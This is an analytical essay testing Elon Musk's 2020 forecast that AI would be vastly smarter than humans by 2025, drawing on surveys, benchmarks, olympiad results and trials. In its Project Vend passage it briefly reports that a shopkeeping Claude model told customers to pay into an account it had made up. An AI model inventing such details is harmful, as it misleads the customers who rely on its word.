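# Elon Musk's July 2020 forecast that AI would be vastly smarter than humans in under five years

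## What Musk said and why he believed it

In July 2020 Elon Musk told the New York Times columnist Maureen Dowd that AI would be vastly smarter than humans in less than five years. Musk, who headed the electric-car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, had more ties to AI research than most industrialists. According to Lieser's *Elon Musk Warns That AI Could Overtake Humanity in 5 Years*, he co-founded the research lab OpenAI in 2015, invested early in DeepMind, the London lab that Google owns, and in 2016 founded Neuralink, which develops links between brains and computers. Neuralink was partly a response to AI. Fortune (2017) reported that Musk wanted it to "avoid AI becoming other".

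Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, though definitions vary, and a prediction can come true under one definition and fail under another. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. A large language model is an AI system trained to predict text. OpenAI had released one, GPT-3, a few weeks before the interview.

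### The phone call

Musk and Dowd spoke by phone for an hour, apparently on Wednesday 22 July. In The Irish Times' reprint of the interview, *Elon Musk*, Dowd writes that Musk had to leave for an earnings call and that he announced a new Tesla factory in Austin, Texas, the same day. Rev's *Tesla (TSLA) Q2 2020 Earnings Call Transcript* (2020) dates the call with that announcement to 22 July. The New York Times published the interview on 25 July, so the five years in his forecast ended in late July 2025, counting from either date.

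Dowd's profile gives AI only a few paragraphs. Most of it is about Musk's life with the musician Grimes, their newborn son, the houses he was selling, the pandemic and the tweet for which he had been fined $20 million. Dowd already knew his views on AI, having written about them at length three years earlier in a Vanity Fair article that Fortune (2017) recommended to anyone curious about his motives. In the Irish Times reprint, a passage on a hack of Twitter accounts comes right after the forecast, with no follow-up about what Musk meant by "smarter".

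Musk told Dowd that "we're headed toward a situation where AI is vastly smarter than humans" and added, "I think that time frame is less than five years from now." By her account, his work with AI at Tesla allowed him to say this "with confidence". He said it did not mean "that everything goes to hell in five years", only that "things get unstable or weird".

Lieser also quotes a remark from the New York Times that is not in the reprint. Musk called DeepMind his "top concern" because it was building the kind of AI that "crushes all humans at all games", and he compared this to *WarGames*, the 1983 film in which a teenager starts what he takes for a game on a military computer and nearly sets off a nuclear war. The remark gives some idea of what Musk had in mind, but it is weak evidence for the forecast. A game has fixed rules and a clear winner, and a program can master one without being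 able to do much else. *Artificial Intelligence Experts Respond to Elon Musk's Dire Warning for U.S. Governors*, a Discover article on one of his earlier warnings, distinguishes general intelligence, the broad reasoning that lets people handle many different tasks, from the ability of an AI that excels at chess but fails when someone asks it to describe a chair. The chair example was already dated by July 2020, since GPT-3 could describe one passably, but the distinction still held. DeepMind's programs could beat everyone at Go but were not close to doing most of what people do with their minds.

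### What the forecast commits him to

Musk's sentence is vaguer than the headlines about it. "Headed toward" can mean moving in a direction or arriving, and "that time frame" has no clear referent because he had not mentioned a time frame before. A defender could therefore say that Musk only claimed AI was moving towards superhuman ability, and that nothing in particular had to exist by 2025.

That defence is weak. A direction has no time frame, so the five years must be the time until something happens, and the only event in the sentence is AI becoming vastly smarter than humans. His next remark fits this reading too, because he would need to reassure listeners that things won't go to hell in five years only if something large were due by then. Unlike in July 2020, Musk gave no date in an earlier interview, which Axios' *Elon Musk* reports, when he said that digital intelligence would exceed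 biological intelligence "by a substantial margin" as algorithms and hardware improved.

Musk seems to have meant that AI would be far smarter than humans within five years. He chose the word "vastly", and a few hours later, on the earnings call, he spoke of a computer being "way smarter" than the very smart people who doubted it. But people talk loosely on the phone, and "vastly" may have been emphasis. He may have meant only that AI would overtake people within five years and pull far ahead some time afterwards. "Humans" could mean the average person, the best expert in each field or all of humanity working together. On the call, he had clever individuals in mind.

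None of this provides a way to test the forecast, because Musk named no task, examination or job that AI would have to do. His 2024 prediction that AI would be "smarter than any one human" by the end of 2025 (Morris, 2024, *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*) was easier to check, though it too left "smarter" undefined. In an earlier conversation, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Elon Musk*, he complained that people conflate many things under the word intelligence, and said that whatever nobody can test comes down to preferences or "untestable beliefs". That complaint nearly applies to his own forecast to Dowd.

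Musk gave no probability. The phrase "with confidence" is Dowd's paraphrase, and Lieser repeats it in a slightly stronger form, writing that the work at Tesla had "given him the confidence" to make the claim. Musk's own words about the date begin with "I think", which suggests he thought it more likely than not, but we can't tell whether he meant 55 per cent or 95.

The most natural reading is that Musk thought AI far more intelligent than very smart people, in all areas, would probably exist by July 2025. The closest standard term is superintelligence. AGI alone would not have fulfilled the forecast, since an AI that merely matches people is not vastly smarter than they are.

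### The blindness of smart people

Musk began by saying why he thought others disagreed with him. He told Dowd that very smart people overlook AI because they "do not think a computer can ever be as smart as they are", which he called hubris. He told Tesla's investors much the same that afternoon, and added that such people are "way dumber than they think they are".

He may have been right about some of them, but explaining why people hold a belief has almost no bearing on the date. The people he describes think a machine will *never* match them. Plenty of others accept that it will but expect it in 2045 or 2060, so the charge of hubris doesn't apply to them. Musk had also been making the argument for a long time. GPT-3, the AI news of that month, comes up in the interview only because it had alarmed Grimes, and his response to her was "Welcome to me circa 10 years ago". The argument was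 as good in 2010 as in 2020, so it can't explain why he arrived at 2025.

### What he saw at Tesla

His work with AI at Tesla is a better kind of reason, because it gave him evidence that most of his critics did not have. That work was mainly on Full Self-Driving, Tesla's name for the software that he expected to make its cars drive themselves. On the earnings call he explained what had impressed him. The older software recognised objects in separate pictures and linked them only weakly over time. Tesla was replacing it with a system that used video from all around the car to follow a three-dimensional scene as it changed. Musk was trying out the newest version on his commute. He said he could almost get from home to work with "no interventions", even through construction, and this made him "very confident" of "the functionality being complete by the end of this year".

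That prediction is a good check on his judgement. He made it on the same day as the forecast to Dowd, about the work he had cited to her and a product he was using himself, and its deadline was five months away instead of five years. He promised the features by then ("traffic lights, stop, turns, everything pretty much"), not a driverless car, and expected a long effort afterwards to make the car reliable. A fair test is therefore whether the features were there by December 2020.

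In October 2020 Tesla gave a small group of early-access users a test version of its self-driving software that could steer on city streets (Hetzner, 2021). "We are starting very slow and very cautiously," Musk said (The Driven, *Tesla begins roll out of full self driving to small group*, 2020). The software changed lanes off the highway, chose which fork to take, and turned left and right. In its release notes, reproduced in Teslascope's *Release Notes*, Tesla told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel because the car "may do the wrong thing at the worst time". In late November Musk was still talking about a wider release by the end of the year, and Electrek (2020) pointed out that the feature had already been due in 2018, in 2019 and earlier in 2020. InsideEVs estimated that the test had perhaps 1,000 users in early 2021.

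Tesla's November 2020 letter to the state of California is more damaging. According to Axios' *Tesla says "Full Self-Driving" software doesn't actually make cars autonomous* (2021), the company listed things its test software could not recognise or respond to, including road debris, emergency vehicles, bad weather, unmapped roads and construction zones. Musk had told investors in July that his car was coping with construction, and perhaps it did on his route. But no driver would call software functionally complete if it could not respond to emergency vehicles, so the prediction failed even in its modest form.

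In December Tesla went further, writing that the finished version of its city-driving feature would remain at Level 2 on the industry's scale of automation, where the car steers and brakes but a person must supervise throughout. The company did "not expect significant enhancements" that would let the software do all the driving, according to the letter's text in Electrek. A month later Musk told investors he was "highly confident" that the car would drive itself more reliably than a human during 2021, as Insurance Journal (2021) reported. Lawyers writing to a regulator have more reason to be modest than a chief executive speaking to shareholders. On the July call Musk had valued full self-driving at $100,000 or more per car. Tesla stood to gain a good deal of money from his confidence in its AI, which is a reason to discount that confidence as evidence.

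Tesla's planned robotaxi service began in Austin on 22 June 2025, a month before the five years were up. Nobody sat behind the wheel, but a Tesla employee rode in the front passenger seat of every car as a safety monitor. Bloomberg News' *Tesla’s Modest Robotaxi Rollout Staged for Retail Investors* reported that the company had "hand-picked" the first riders from friendly investors and influencers. There were ten cars, according to Engadget's *Tesla’s first Robotaxi rides kick off in Austin, Texas*, and on many of the livestreams the monitor kept hold of a handle that may have held emergency controls. Fortune (2025) reported that a Tesla screen in a photograph showed 112 rides covering 499 miles. One car began a left turn, swerved back and briefly drove in the oncoming lane.

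Driverless service did arrive, but years later than Musk had predicted. By August 2026 the Austin cars seemed to be running without staff on board (Bonk, 2026, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*). In December the service covered eight cities in Texas and Florida (刘, 2026, *特斯拉股东大会划重点*, a report on Tesla's shareholder meeting). Tesla counts 10 million driverless miles (新浪汽车, 2026, *特斯拉股东大会*). Cars sold to customers were slower to change. In December 2025 California's Department of Motor Vehicles ruled that the label "Full Self-Driving Capability" was misleading because cars with those features could not operate as autonomous vehicles; by then Tesla sold the software as "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" (California DMV, 2025, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*).

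Driving may be a poor guide to AI in general. A car has to be right nearly every time because a single error can kill, while a machine might outthink people at mathematics or law and still make occasional mistakes. This difference would weaken any attempt to refute the forecast from Tesla's record alone. It would weaken Musk's case just as much, because experience with driving software would then be no basis for saying that AI as a whole would pass human intelligence by 2025.

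### Points on a curve

Musk gave one more reason on the earnings call, the only one that could in principle produce a date. "If you plot the points on a curve," he said, "it'll be kind of obvious where it's headed." He was talking about cars, but he immediately moved on to "AI in general" and his decade of warnings about it. He never said what the curve measures, and it seems to refer first to the reliability of Tesla's software and then to the progress of AI.

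Extrapolation is a respectable way to forecast technology, but getting a date from it requires a quantity to measure, its growth rate and a target level. For cars these can at least be written down. Musk called the work ahead a "March of Nines", from 99 per cent reliability to 99.9 to 99.99, with each extra nine meaning a tenth as many failures. In a memo on its March 2021 conference call with Tesla, the California department noted that the cars would need to go 1 or 2 million miles per driver interaction to reach the higher levels of automation, International Business Times reported. A car that needed help every 100 miles would have to improve tenfold four times to reach a million miles. That would take two years if each step took six months, or eight if each took two years. The direction of progress would be obvious in either case, even though the dates are six years apart.

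When the officials asked Tesla about this, the company told them that "Elon is extrapolating on the rates of improvement" when he talks about full autonomy, according to the same memo. Tesla could not say whether that rate would make its cars fully autonomous by the end of 2021. Insurance Journal reported that the department, citing CJ Moore, an engineer on Tesla's driving team, said Musk's tweet on the subject "does not match engineering reality".

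Musk had less basis for his forecast about AI in general. He named no quantity or rate of growth, and "vastly smarter than humans" is not a measurable threshold. He had also just explained to the same investors why early progress can mislead, but he did not apply that warning to his five-year forecast. He had told them that getting the features working would look like a giant improvement, but that the "real work" came afterwards, with a "massive amount" of it needed for every further tenfold gain in reliability.

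## How the forecast was received in 2020

Newspapers and websites repeated the forecast within days, and most of them altered it. Musk's sentence was vague, so the outlets that paraphrased it had to decide what he meant, and their interpretations differed.

### The claim in the papers

*Elon Musk claims AI will overtake humans 'in less than five years'* (Cuthbertson, 2020), published in the Independent on 27 July, opened by warning that humans "risk being overtaken" by AI within five years. Musk had told Dowd what he thought would happen, but the Independent described a risk, which no outcome in 2025 could have disproved. "Overtaken" also leaves out Musk's "vastly", since an AI only slightly smarter than people would already have overtaken them.

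Further down, Cuthbertson reports Musk as saying that "current trends suggest" AI could overtake humans by 2025. The interview contains nothing about trends, and the phrase makes the forecast sound like an extrapolation from data. Musk had talked about points on a curve in a call with Tesla's investors, but he gave them no numbers, and Cuthbertson does not mention the call.

The Indian news agency IANS stated the forecast more firmly than Musk had. In its text, published in OrissaPOST's *Artificial Intelligence will beat humans in 5 years, says Elon Musk* (2020), Musk says that AI will be "vastly smarter" than any human and "would overtake us by 2025". The same sentence appears in Swarajya's *Artificial Intelligence Will Be Vastly Smarter Than Humans Within Five Years* (2020). The agency kept "vastly" but dropped "I think" and changed "humans" to "any human". The new wording requires AI to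 outdo the cleverest individual, which is only one reading of "humans", though probably close to the one Musk had in mind. "By 2025" may also make the deadline some months earlier.

Lieser, in the National Interest, wrote of a "strong possibility" that AI would overtake humans. That is weaker than Musk's "I think", because people call even a 30 per cent chance a strong possibility when the stakes are high enough. In 2025, someone who knew the forecast only from Lieser's opening could have concluded that Musk had merely raised a possibility, while a reader of the IANS version would have had an unqualified prediction to check. However, all three reports quote Musk's sentence further down, along with his remark that things would only get "unstable or weird".

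### Kurzweil's two dates

To show how bold Musk's forecast was, Cuthbertson compared it with that of the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who had put the singularity at around 2045. Cuthbertson used the term to mean the point when machine intelligence passes human intelligence and then accelerates beyond comprehension. The trade site AI News made the same comparison a day later, in an article that the blog brianobrienny (2020) reposted as *Musk predicts AI will be superior to humans within five years*. The article also shares the Independent's phrase about current trends, so AI News may well have taken both from the Independent.

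On this comparison Musk was 20 years ahead of Kurzweil. But Kurzweil has a much earlier date for human-level AI. "By 2029 it will match any person," he says in Fox 35 Orlando's *Elon Musk predicts AI will likely be smarter than 'all humans combined'*, adding that he first said so in 1999. Musk's event falls between Kurzweil's two, because AI that is vastly smarter than humans has gone well past matching them but need not have set off runaway progress. The gap between their forecasts was therefore more than four years and perhaps much less than 20. AI News also chose poorly in using Kurzweil to represent other experts, because by his own account most people at a Stanford conference on his 1999 prediction thought human-level AI would take a century.

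AI News did at least end by saying that the prediction "perhaps needs to be taken with a pinch of salt", though it gave no reason beyond the contrast with Kurzweil.

### What researchers had said in May

None of these reports quotes an AI researcher on whether Musk was right. The columnist Peter Isackson answered him directly on 4 August in Fair Observer's *Artificial Intelligence Will Never Be as Smart as Elon Musk* (2020), whose headline takes almost exactly the position that Musk had accused clever people of holding. Named critics with a background in AI came later and were responding to a different forecast. Marcus and Wadhwa (2022) challenged Musk to bet on a later date or admit that his pronouncements were "off-the-cuff hunches".

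The closest thing to an expert response came two months before the interview, on 12 May 2020, when the business channel CNBC reported that several unnamed AI researchers thought Musk's comments on AI were inappropriate. Smith (2020), in *Elon Musk tweets 'Facebook sucks' at company's Head of AI after criticism*, quotes some of them. An executive at an AI company complained that Musk's "loose remarks" gave the public an unrealistic idea of how mature the technology was. A researcher at a British university said that Musk "makes up such nonsense", but added that "he delivers such extraordinary things" and wondered whether the visionary talk was a trick for getting products to market.

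The next day Jerome Pesenti, Facebook's head of AI, wrote on Twitter that Musk "has no idea" about AI. He added that there was "no such thing as AGI" and that the field was "nowhere near" human intelligence. Musk replied "Facebook sucks" on the Thursday, according to Rogers of Fox News. Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, then pointed out that Tesla's engineers relied on PyTorch, free software that Facebook had largely written.

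Pesenti's two claims are hard to reconcile. In a follow-up that appears in TNW's *Facebook's head of AI thinks Elon Musk has no idea*, he called AGI "a meaningless concept", which would mean that a forecast of AGI can be neither early nor late. But his claim that AI is nowhere near human intelligence assumes that the distance can be judged, and this is the claim that bears on Musk's date. Pesenti gave no estimate of his own. He was mostly concerned that talk of machines taking over distracted people from problems such as fairness. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, had made a similar complaint to Discover in 2017, citing jobs and weapons as the neglected problems.

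The quarrel shows that some prominent people in the field thought little of Musk's judgement on AI, but it is weak evidence about what the field expected. CNBC's sources were anonymous and few. Facebook's people had also clashed with Musk before. Business Insider's *Facebook's head of AI says Elon Musk 'has no idea'* (2020) reports that Mark Zuckerberg called him "irresponsible" in 2017 and LeCun called him "nuts" in 2018.

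### Other forecasts of the time

Surveys are a better guide. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) asked 352 machine-learning researchers in mid-2016 when AI would reach various levels. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) put similar questions to a new sample in late 2019 and used 296 of the responses. The website Metaculus also combines its users' predictions, and The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reports its early figures.

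Two people published their own forecasts of when advanced AI would arrive within weeks of the interview. The machine-learning researcher Alex Irpan gave his in August, in *My AI Timelines Have Sped Up* (2020). Ajeya Cotra, who worked for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, posted a long draft report in September. Her *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) restates the report's conclusions.

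| Forecast | What has to happen | When |
|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 10% by 2025, 50% by about 2061 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | Machines collectively do over 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them | 50% by 2060 |
| Metaculus, early 2020 | One system does a set of tasks easy for a typical college graduate, including school mathematics and a video game | Median 2050 |
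| Irpan, August 2020 | AI matches or exceeds humans at 95% or more of economically valuable work | 10% by 2035, 50% by 2045, 90% by 2070 |
| Cotra, September 2020 | "Transformative" AI changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did | About 15% by 2036, median about 2050 |

The earliest date in the table for a 50% chance of meeting any of its definitions is 2045. What Musk predicted was harder to achieve, since AI could meet every one of those definitions without being vastly smarter than people.

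Few forecasters had considered a claim as strong as Musk's. Grace and colleagues asked researchers how likely it was that AI would be "vastly better" than humans at all tasks two years after first surpassing them, and the median answer was 10 per cent. Multiplying that by the 10 per cent chance of AI surpassing humans by 2025 gives about a 1 per cent chance of vastly better AI by 2027, and less by July 2025. This estimate is crude because it combines an average with a median, but Musk's forecast was still very far from the researchers' views.

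Etzioni had put the question more directly in a 2016 poll of Fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a senior group in the field. Walsh's *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) reports that none of those who answered expected superintelligence within ten years, 7.5 per cent expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5 per cent in more than 25 years, and 25 per cent never. Musk's complaint about clever people who think a computer can never match them applies, at most, to the quarter who answered never. The other three quarters expected superintelligence, but not nearly as soon as he did.

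Enthusiasts' forecasts were not much closer to Musk's. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, polled four groups in 2012 and 2013, the largest of which, by Walsh's count, came from a conference on AGI. The median respondent across the groups gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by around 2040 to 2050 and expected superintelligence within 30 years after that.

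The surveys do not support Pesenti's phrase "nowhere near" either. A 10 per cent chance of machines beating people at every task by 2025 is low, but far too high to fit that description.

### GPT-3

The surveys all came before GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, the numbers a neural network adjusts during training, compared with 1.5 billion in its predecessor, GPT-2. OpenAI trained it to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection taken mostly from the web. It had no separate training for translation, arithmetic or anagrams, but it could attempt all of them when a user typed in a few worked examples and a new case. According to Gwern's *The Scaling Hypothesis*, researchers showed "remarkably little interest" at first, and the public noticed only when OpenAI let some outsiders try it. On 13 July, less than two weeks before Dowd's interview appeared,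 a programmer showed it turning plain descriptions of a web page's layout into working code.

People like Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, were impressed by how little OpenAI had needed to invent. GPT-3 continued the curve that smaller models had followed, though many researchers had expected returns to diminish as models grew. Its ability to pick up tasks from examples came from size and data alone. If so, closing much of the remaining gap with human ability might depend more on buying computer chips than on making discoveries, which nobody can schedule.

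Irpan changed his mind for a more specific reason. He had thought that progress would stall for lack of labels, the descriptions that people attach to training data so that a model can learn from them. Producing ten times as many labels takes roughly ten times the labour, whereas a model ten times larger can be built without ten times as many engineers. But GPT-3 learned from messy web text that nobody had checked sentence by sentence. Irpan also raised his guess at how much of the progress towards AGI would come from computing power, from 50 to 65 per cent. He brought his 10 per cent date forward from 2045 to 2035, and his 50 per cent date forward by five years.

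Irpan says he had revised his dates before people began playing with GPT-3, and that the model only prompted him to write about it. He admits that the particular years come from "a gut feeling". But he was a specialist who was impressed by the same summer's progress and said so, and his even-odds date was still 20 years after Musk's.

### Doubting the date, believing the direction

Sceptics in July 2020 could make a good case by listing what GPT-3 lacked, as Irpan does, without claiming that machines would never think. GPT-3 could take in only a limited stretch of text at once, it had no goals, and users had to learn how to phrase requests to get the best results. Irpan guessed that giving such a system intentions would be far harder than it sounded. It was also uncertain whether the scaling trend would continue, since the published scaling laws began to contradict one another at around a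 trillion parameters, less than ten times GPT-3's size. For Musk to be right, researchers had to overcome these problems, reach human level in every area and then go far beyond it, all within five years.

One reason to take the direction of Musk's forecast seriously is that the experts' dates were poor. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. The questions are nearly the same, but the first group gave even odds within 45 years and the second within 122. Zhang and colleagues report that between 2016 and 2019 the forecast for an AI-written bestseller moved from 2059 to 2034, while the one for human-level AI barely moved. Irpan recalls that Rémi Coulom, a specialist in computer Go, thought superhuman play was about ten years off, two years before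 DeepMind's AlphaGo achieved it. Gwern concluded that AI researchers had "no coherent model of how AI progress happens" and that their reassurances were worthless.

That is a fair criticism of the surveys, but it does little to support Musk's forecast, since he had no model either. If nobody knows when something will happen, it is sensible to spread the probability over many years, including 2025, rather than put more than half of it on the next five.

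Cotra based her forecast on a model, which Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* explains. She estimated how much computation it would take to train a sufficiently capable AI, largely by comparison with the human brain, and then projected when falling prices, rising budgets and better algorithms would bring that amount within reach. AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021) records her describing the target as AI that would make the economy grow about ten times faster. She put the probability of reaching it by 2036 at about 15 per cent. In *Draft report on AI timelines* she warned that her numbers were "very much in flux" and that she had written most of the text before July.

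Gwern expected models to grow a hundredfold or more but gave no date for AGI. He thought GPT-3 was unlikely to lead many organisations to change how they did research, let alone set off an arms race.

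## Whether AI was vastly smarter than humans by July 2025

Musk never defined "smarter", so a test of the forecast has to try several meanings. From weakest to strongest, AI in July 2025 could have been

- better than people at some intellectual tasks,
- better than a typical person at most intellectual tasks,
- better than any one person at nearly all of them, or
- better than any one person at nearly all of them by a wide margin.

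"Vastly smarter than humans" most naturally has the last of these meanings. It could possibly mean "better than any one person at nearly all tasks" if Musk used "vastly" only for emphasis. It is unlikely to mean smarter than a typical person, because about half of all people are smarter than average and nobody would call them smarter than humans. It can't mean better at only some tasks, since programs could already beat everyone at Go.

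By 2024, Musk seems to have expected less. Morris reports that Musk predicted that year only that AI would be smarter than any one human, and the date he gave was five months after the July 2025 deadline.

### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

The best evidence for Musk's forecast came in the last week of the five years, when two companies announced AI results on the International Mathematical Olympiad. In this yearly contest, high-school students get two sessions of four and a half hours to solve six problems. On 19 July, OpenAI announced that an unreleased language model had solved five of the 2025 problems and scored 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal. Two days later, Google DeepMind announced the same score for a version of its Gemini model called Deep Think.

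In 2020, GPT-3 impressed people by attempting arithmetic. By July 2025, systems from OpenAI and DeepMind were solving International Math Olympiad problems under conditions close to those for students. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) reproduces OpenAI's statement, which describes the same time limits, no tools and no internet. OpenAI had three former medallists grade each proof, while DeepMind submitted its proofs to the olympiad's own coordinators. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) explains that DeepMind's 2024 entry needed experts to translate the problems into a formal language, and then two to three days of computation. The new system read the problems in English and finished within the time limit, though DeepMind had given it a collection of good solutions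 and some general hints.

Even so, the AI systems did not beat the best humans at this contest. In *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?*, the New York University professors Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus count 26 students out of 630 who scored higher than the AI systems and another 45 who got the same 35 points. Six students fully solved the last problem, on which neither AI system earned a point. The contestants were also teenagers, not professional mathematicians, whose work consists largely of things the olympiad does not test, such as deciding which problems are worth working on.

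The medals also provide little evidence of how fast AI was improving. According to Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), the five solved problems were no harder than ones that AI could already solve, and the sixth was far harder than anything it had managed. Epoch AI was impressed by the systems' reliability, since they made no logical slips with one submission each. But they could still be clumsy. In the easiest problem, both filled paragraphs with algebra to prove a step that a person can cover in a sentence, because it is obvious from a picture.

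Publicly available models were weaker at proofs. Davis and Marcus cite a test on the same six problems in which Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 13 points and no other model averaged more than 7, all short of a bronze medal. Models did much better in contests that ask only for final answers. *MathArena* (2025), a benchmark built from newly released competitions, lists Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro among the models that outperformed the top 1 per cent of human participants.

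### Grok 4 and its exam results

Musk's company xAI launched its model Grok 4 on 9 July 2025. He called it the smartest AI in the world and, according to Hetzner (2025) in *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*, "smarter than almost all graduate students in all disciplines simultaneously". This was a much weaker claim than his forecast, since graduate students are not the best people in their fields and he said only "almost all" of them. The Decoder's *Musk unveils Grok 4 as xAI’s new AI model* reports that he also conceded that Grok 4 sometimes lacked common sense and had not yet made a scientific discovery.

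Much of his claim depends on the word "simultaneously". Nearly 1,000 experts wrote the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, the test that xAI stressed most, and they cover more than 100 disciplines, from classics to quantum chemistry. Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’* gives xAI's results: 25.4 per cent for Grok 4 alone, 38.6 per cent with tools such as web search, and 44.4 per cent for Grok 4 Heavy, which uses several agents on each question. The best rival, Google's Gemini, scored 26.9 per cent with tools.

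Probably nobody alive could get 44 per cent on that exam unaided. But nearly every question has a specialist somewhere who could answer it, so Grok 4 did worse than the relevant expert on more than half of them. The exam is also harder for AI than a random set of expert questions would be, because its makers filtered the questions against the best language models of the time (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*).

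xAI's other results were less striking. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a puzzle test of humanlike general intelligence called ARC-AGI-2, checked Grok 4 on puzzles that xAI had not seen. The model scored 15.9 per cent, nearly double the previous best for a commercial model, and left about five puzzles in six unsolved. In contest mathematics, Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4’s math capabilities* puts it at 88 per cent, against 85 for the best earlier models. An editor at the AI education company DataCamp who tried Grok 4 told Scientific American that it was strong on mathematics and programming but fell short when he gave it a 170-page document to analyse.

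### Work that takes longer than an exam question

Exams and contests consist of short problems with clear answers. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, studied how models perform on longer work. Kwa and colleagues, most of them METR staff, timed skilled professionals on software tasks that took between a few seconds and many hours, then gave the same tasks to AI models. For each model, they fitted a curve of success rate against human completion time and used it to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human time, that it completes half the time.

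In the March 2025 version of the paper, the best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a time horizon of about 50 minutes. The current version gives a horizon of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. If a model has to succeed 80 per cent of the time, its horizon is four to six times shorter, which would be somewhat over 20 minutes for o3.

The comparison between AI and people is less lopsided than a time horizon of an hour or two suggests. People succeeded in only 286 of their 558 attempts at the longer tasks, and Kwa and colleagues based their times on those successes. When AI agents do finish a task, they are typically several times faster than people, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Difficulty also doesn't rise evenly with the time a task takes a person. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of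 AI time horizons*, reanalysed the data and found that tasks taking a person anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours was much harder than getting from 3 minutes to 30.

The tasks also make the models look more capable because each is self-contained and a computer can score the result, whereas much real work involves other people and vague goals. Models did worse on messier tasks, such as those where they had to search for information. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), a summary of the March results, describes the best models as "vastly better than humans" at predicting text and at knowledge tasks. Yet the same models could not reliably do the work of a remote assistant.

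METR then ran a randomised trial with programmers, described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks in software projects they had worked on for five years on average. For most tasks, a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, mostly Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The developers had expected AI to save them 24 per cent of their time, and afterwards still believed it had saved them 20 per cent.

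A trial of sixteen developers can't show that AI slowed programmers in general, and Becker and colleagues warn against reading the result that way. These developers knew their code unusually well, the projects were huge, and better models were available by July. AI might well have sped up the same people on a small new project. The trial also measured people working with AI, not AI working alone. But if the models had been vastly better programmers than the developers, the developers could have handed over their tasks and finished early. Instead they accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the models' suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up AI code.

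*Project Vend* describes Anthropic's test of a model on a task easier than expert programming. For about a month in spring 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. It chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over a messaging system, while people did the physical work. The shop lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs $15 online, the model replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It also told customers to pay into an account it had made up, and it sold metal cubes for less than they cost. After an employee asked why it gave staff a discount when nearly all its customers were staff, it announced an end to discounts but was offering them again within days.

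Anthropic says it would not hire the model as a shopkeeper, but attributes many of its mistakes to poor tools and instructions. Customers also enjoyed tricking it, and no human ran the same shop for comparison. xAI reports that in a simulated version of the job, Grok 4 ended with an average of $4,694 and people with $844. The contrast may be partly because Grok 4 was a newer model, but the haggling and joking of customers in the real shop probably explain a good deal of it too.

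### Marcus's five tests

All this evidence comes from tests that researchers designed for other purposes. Marcus had proposed a standard specifically for one of Musk's forecasts, though not this one. In 2022 Musk said he expected AGI by 2029, and Marcus replied in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider* with five things he thought AI would still be unable to do by then. He offered a bet that Musk would win if AI could do three of them, and later added that a single system had to do all three.

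| Test | Met by July 2025? |
|---|---|
| Watch a film and say accurately what is going on, including the characters' motives | Doubtful |
| Read a novel and reliably answer questions about it, going beyond the literal text | Perhaps |
| Work as a competent cook in any kitchen | No |
| Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | No |
| Turn any proof from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check | No |

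The film and the novel are hard to judge because the answer depends on how much reliability Marcus would have demanded. The other three are clearer. No robot could cook in a stranger's kitchen. A model that failed half the time at two-hour programming tasks could not reliably write 10,000 lines without a bug. On proofs, Epoch AI mentions a system from the company Harmonic that solved five of the 2025 olympiad problems in formal language, but contest problems are very different from arbitrary published mathematics. So even a generous judge would have credited AI with at most two of the five tasks, and Musk needed three.

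Marcus is a sceptic, and he picked things that machines were bad at. Cooking takes dexterity as well as intelligence, and few people could pass the last two tests. But he meant the tests to show whether AI had the flexibility and reliability of human intelligence. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, accepted that as a definition of AGI. AI would have to far exceed that standard for Musk's 2020 forecast to be right.

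### Which readings came true

AI was certainly better than people at some intellectual tasks in July 2025, as it had been in July 2020.

If the forecast meant that AI would be better than a typical person at most mental tasks, whether it came true depends on what counts as a task. METR's results are hardly evidence against this reading, because METR compared AI with professionals and a typical person can't program at all. AI easily beat a typical person at questions that someone can answer in a few minutes, but a typical person would probably have done better at keeping a shop going for a month or managing somebody's diary. People's mental work includes plenty of both kinds of task, so the forecast was about half true on this reading.

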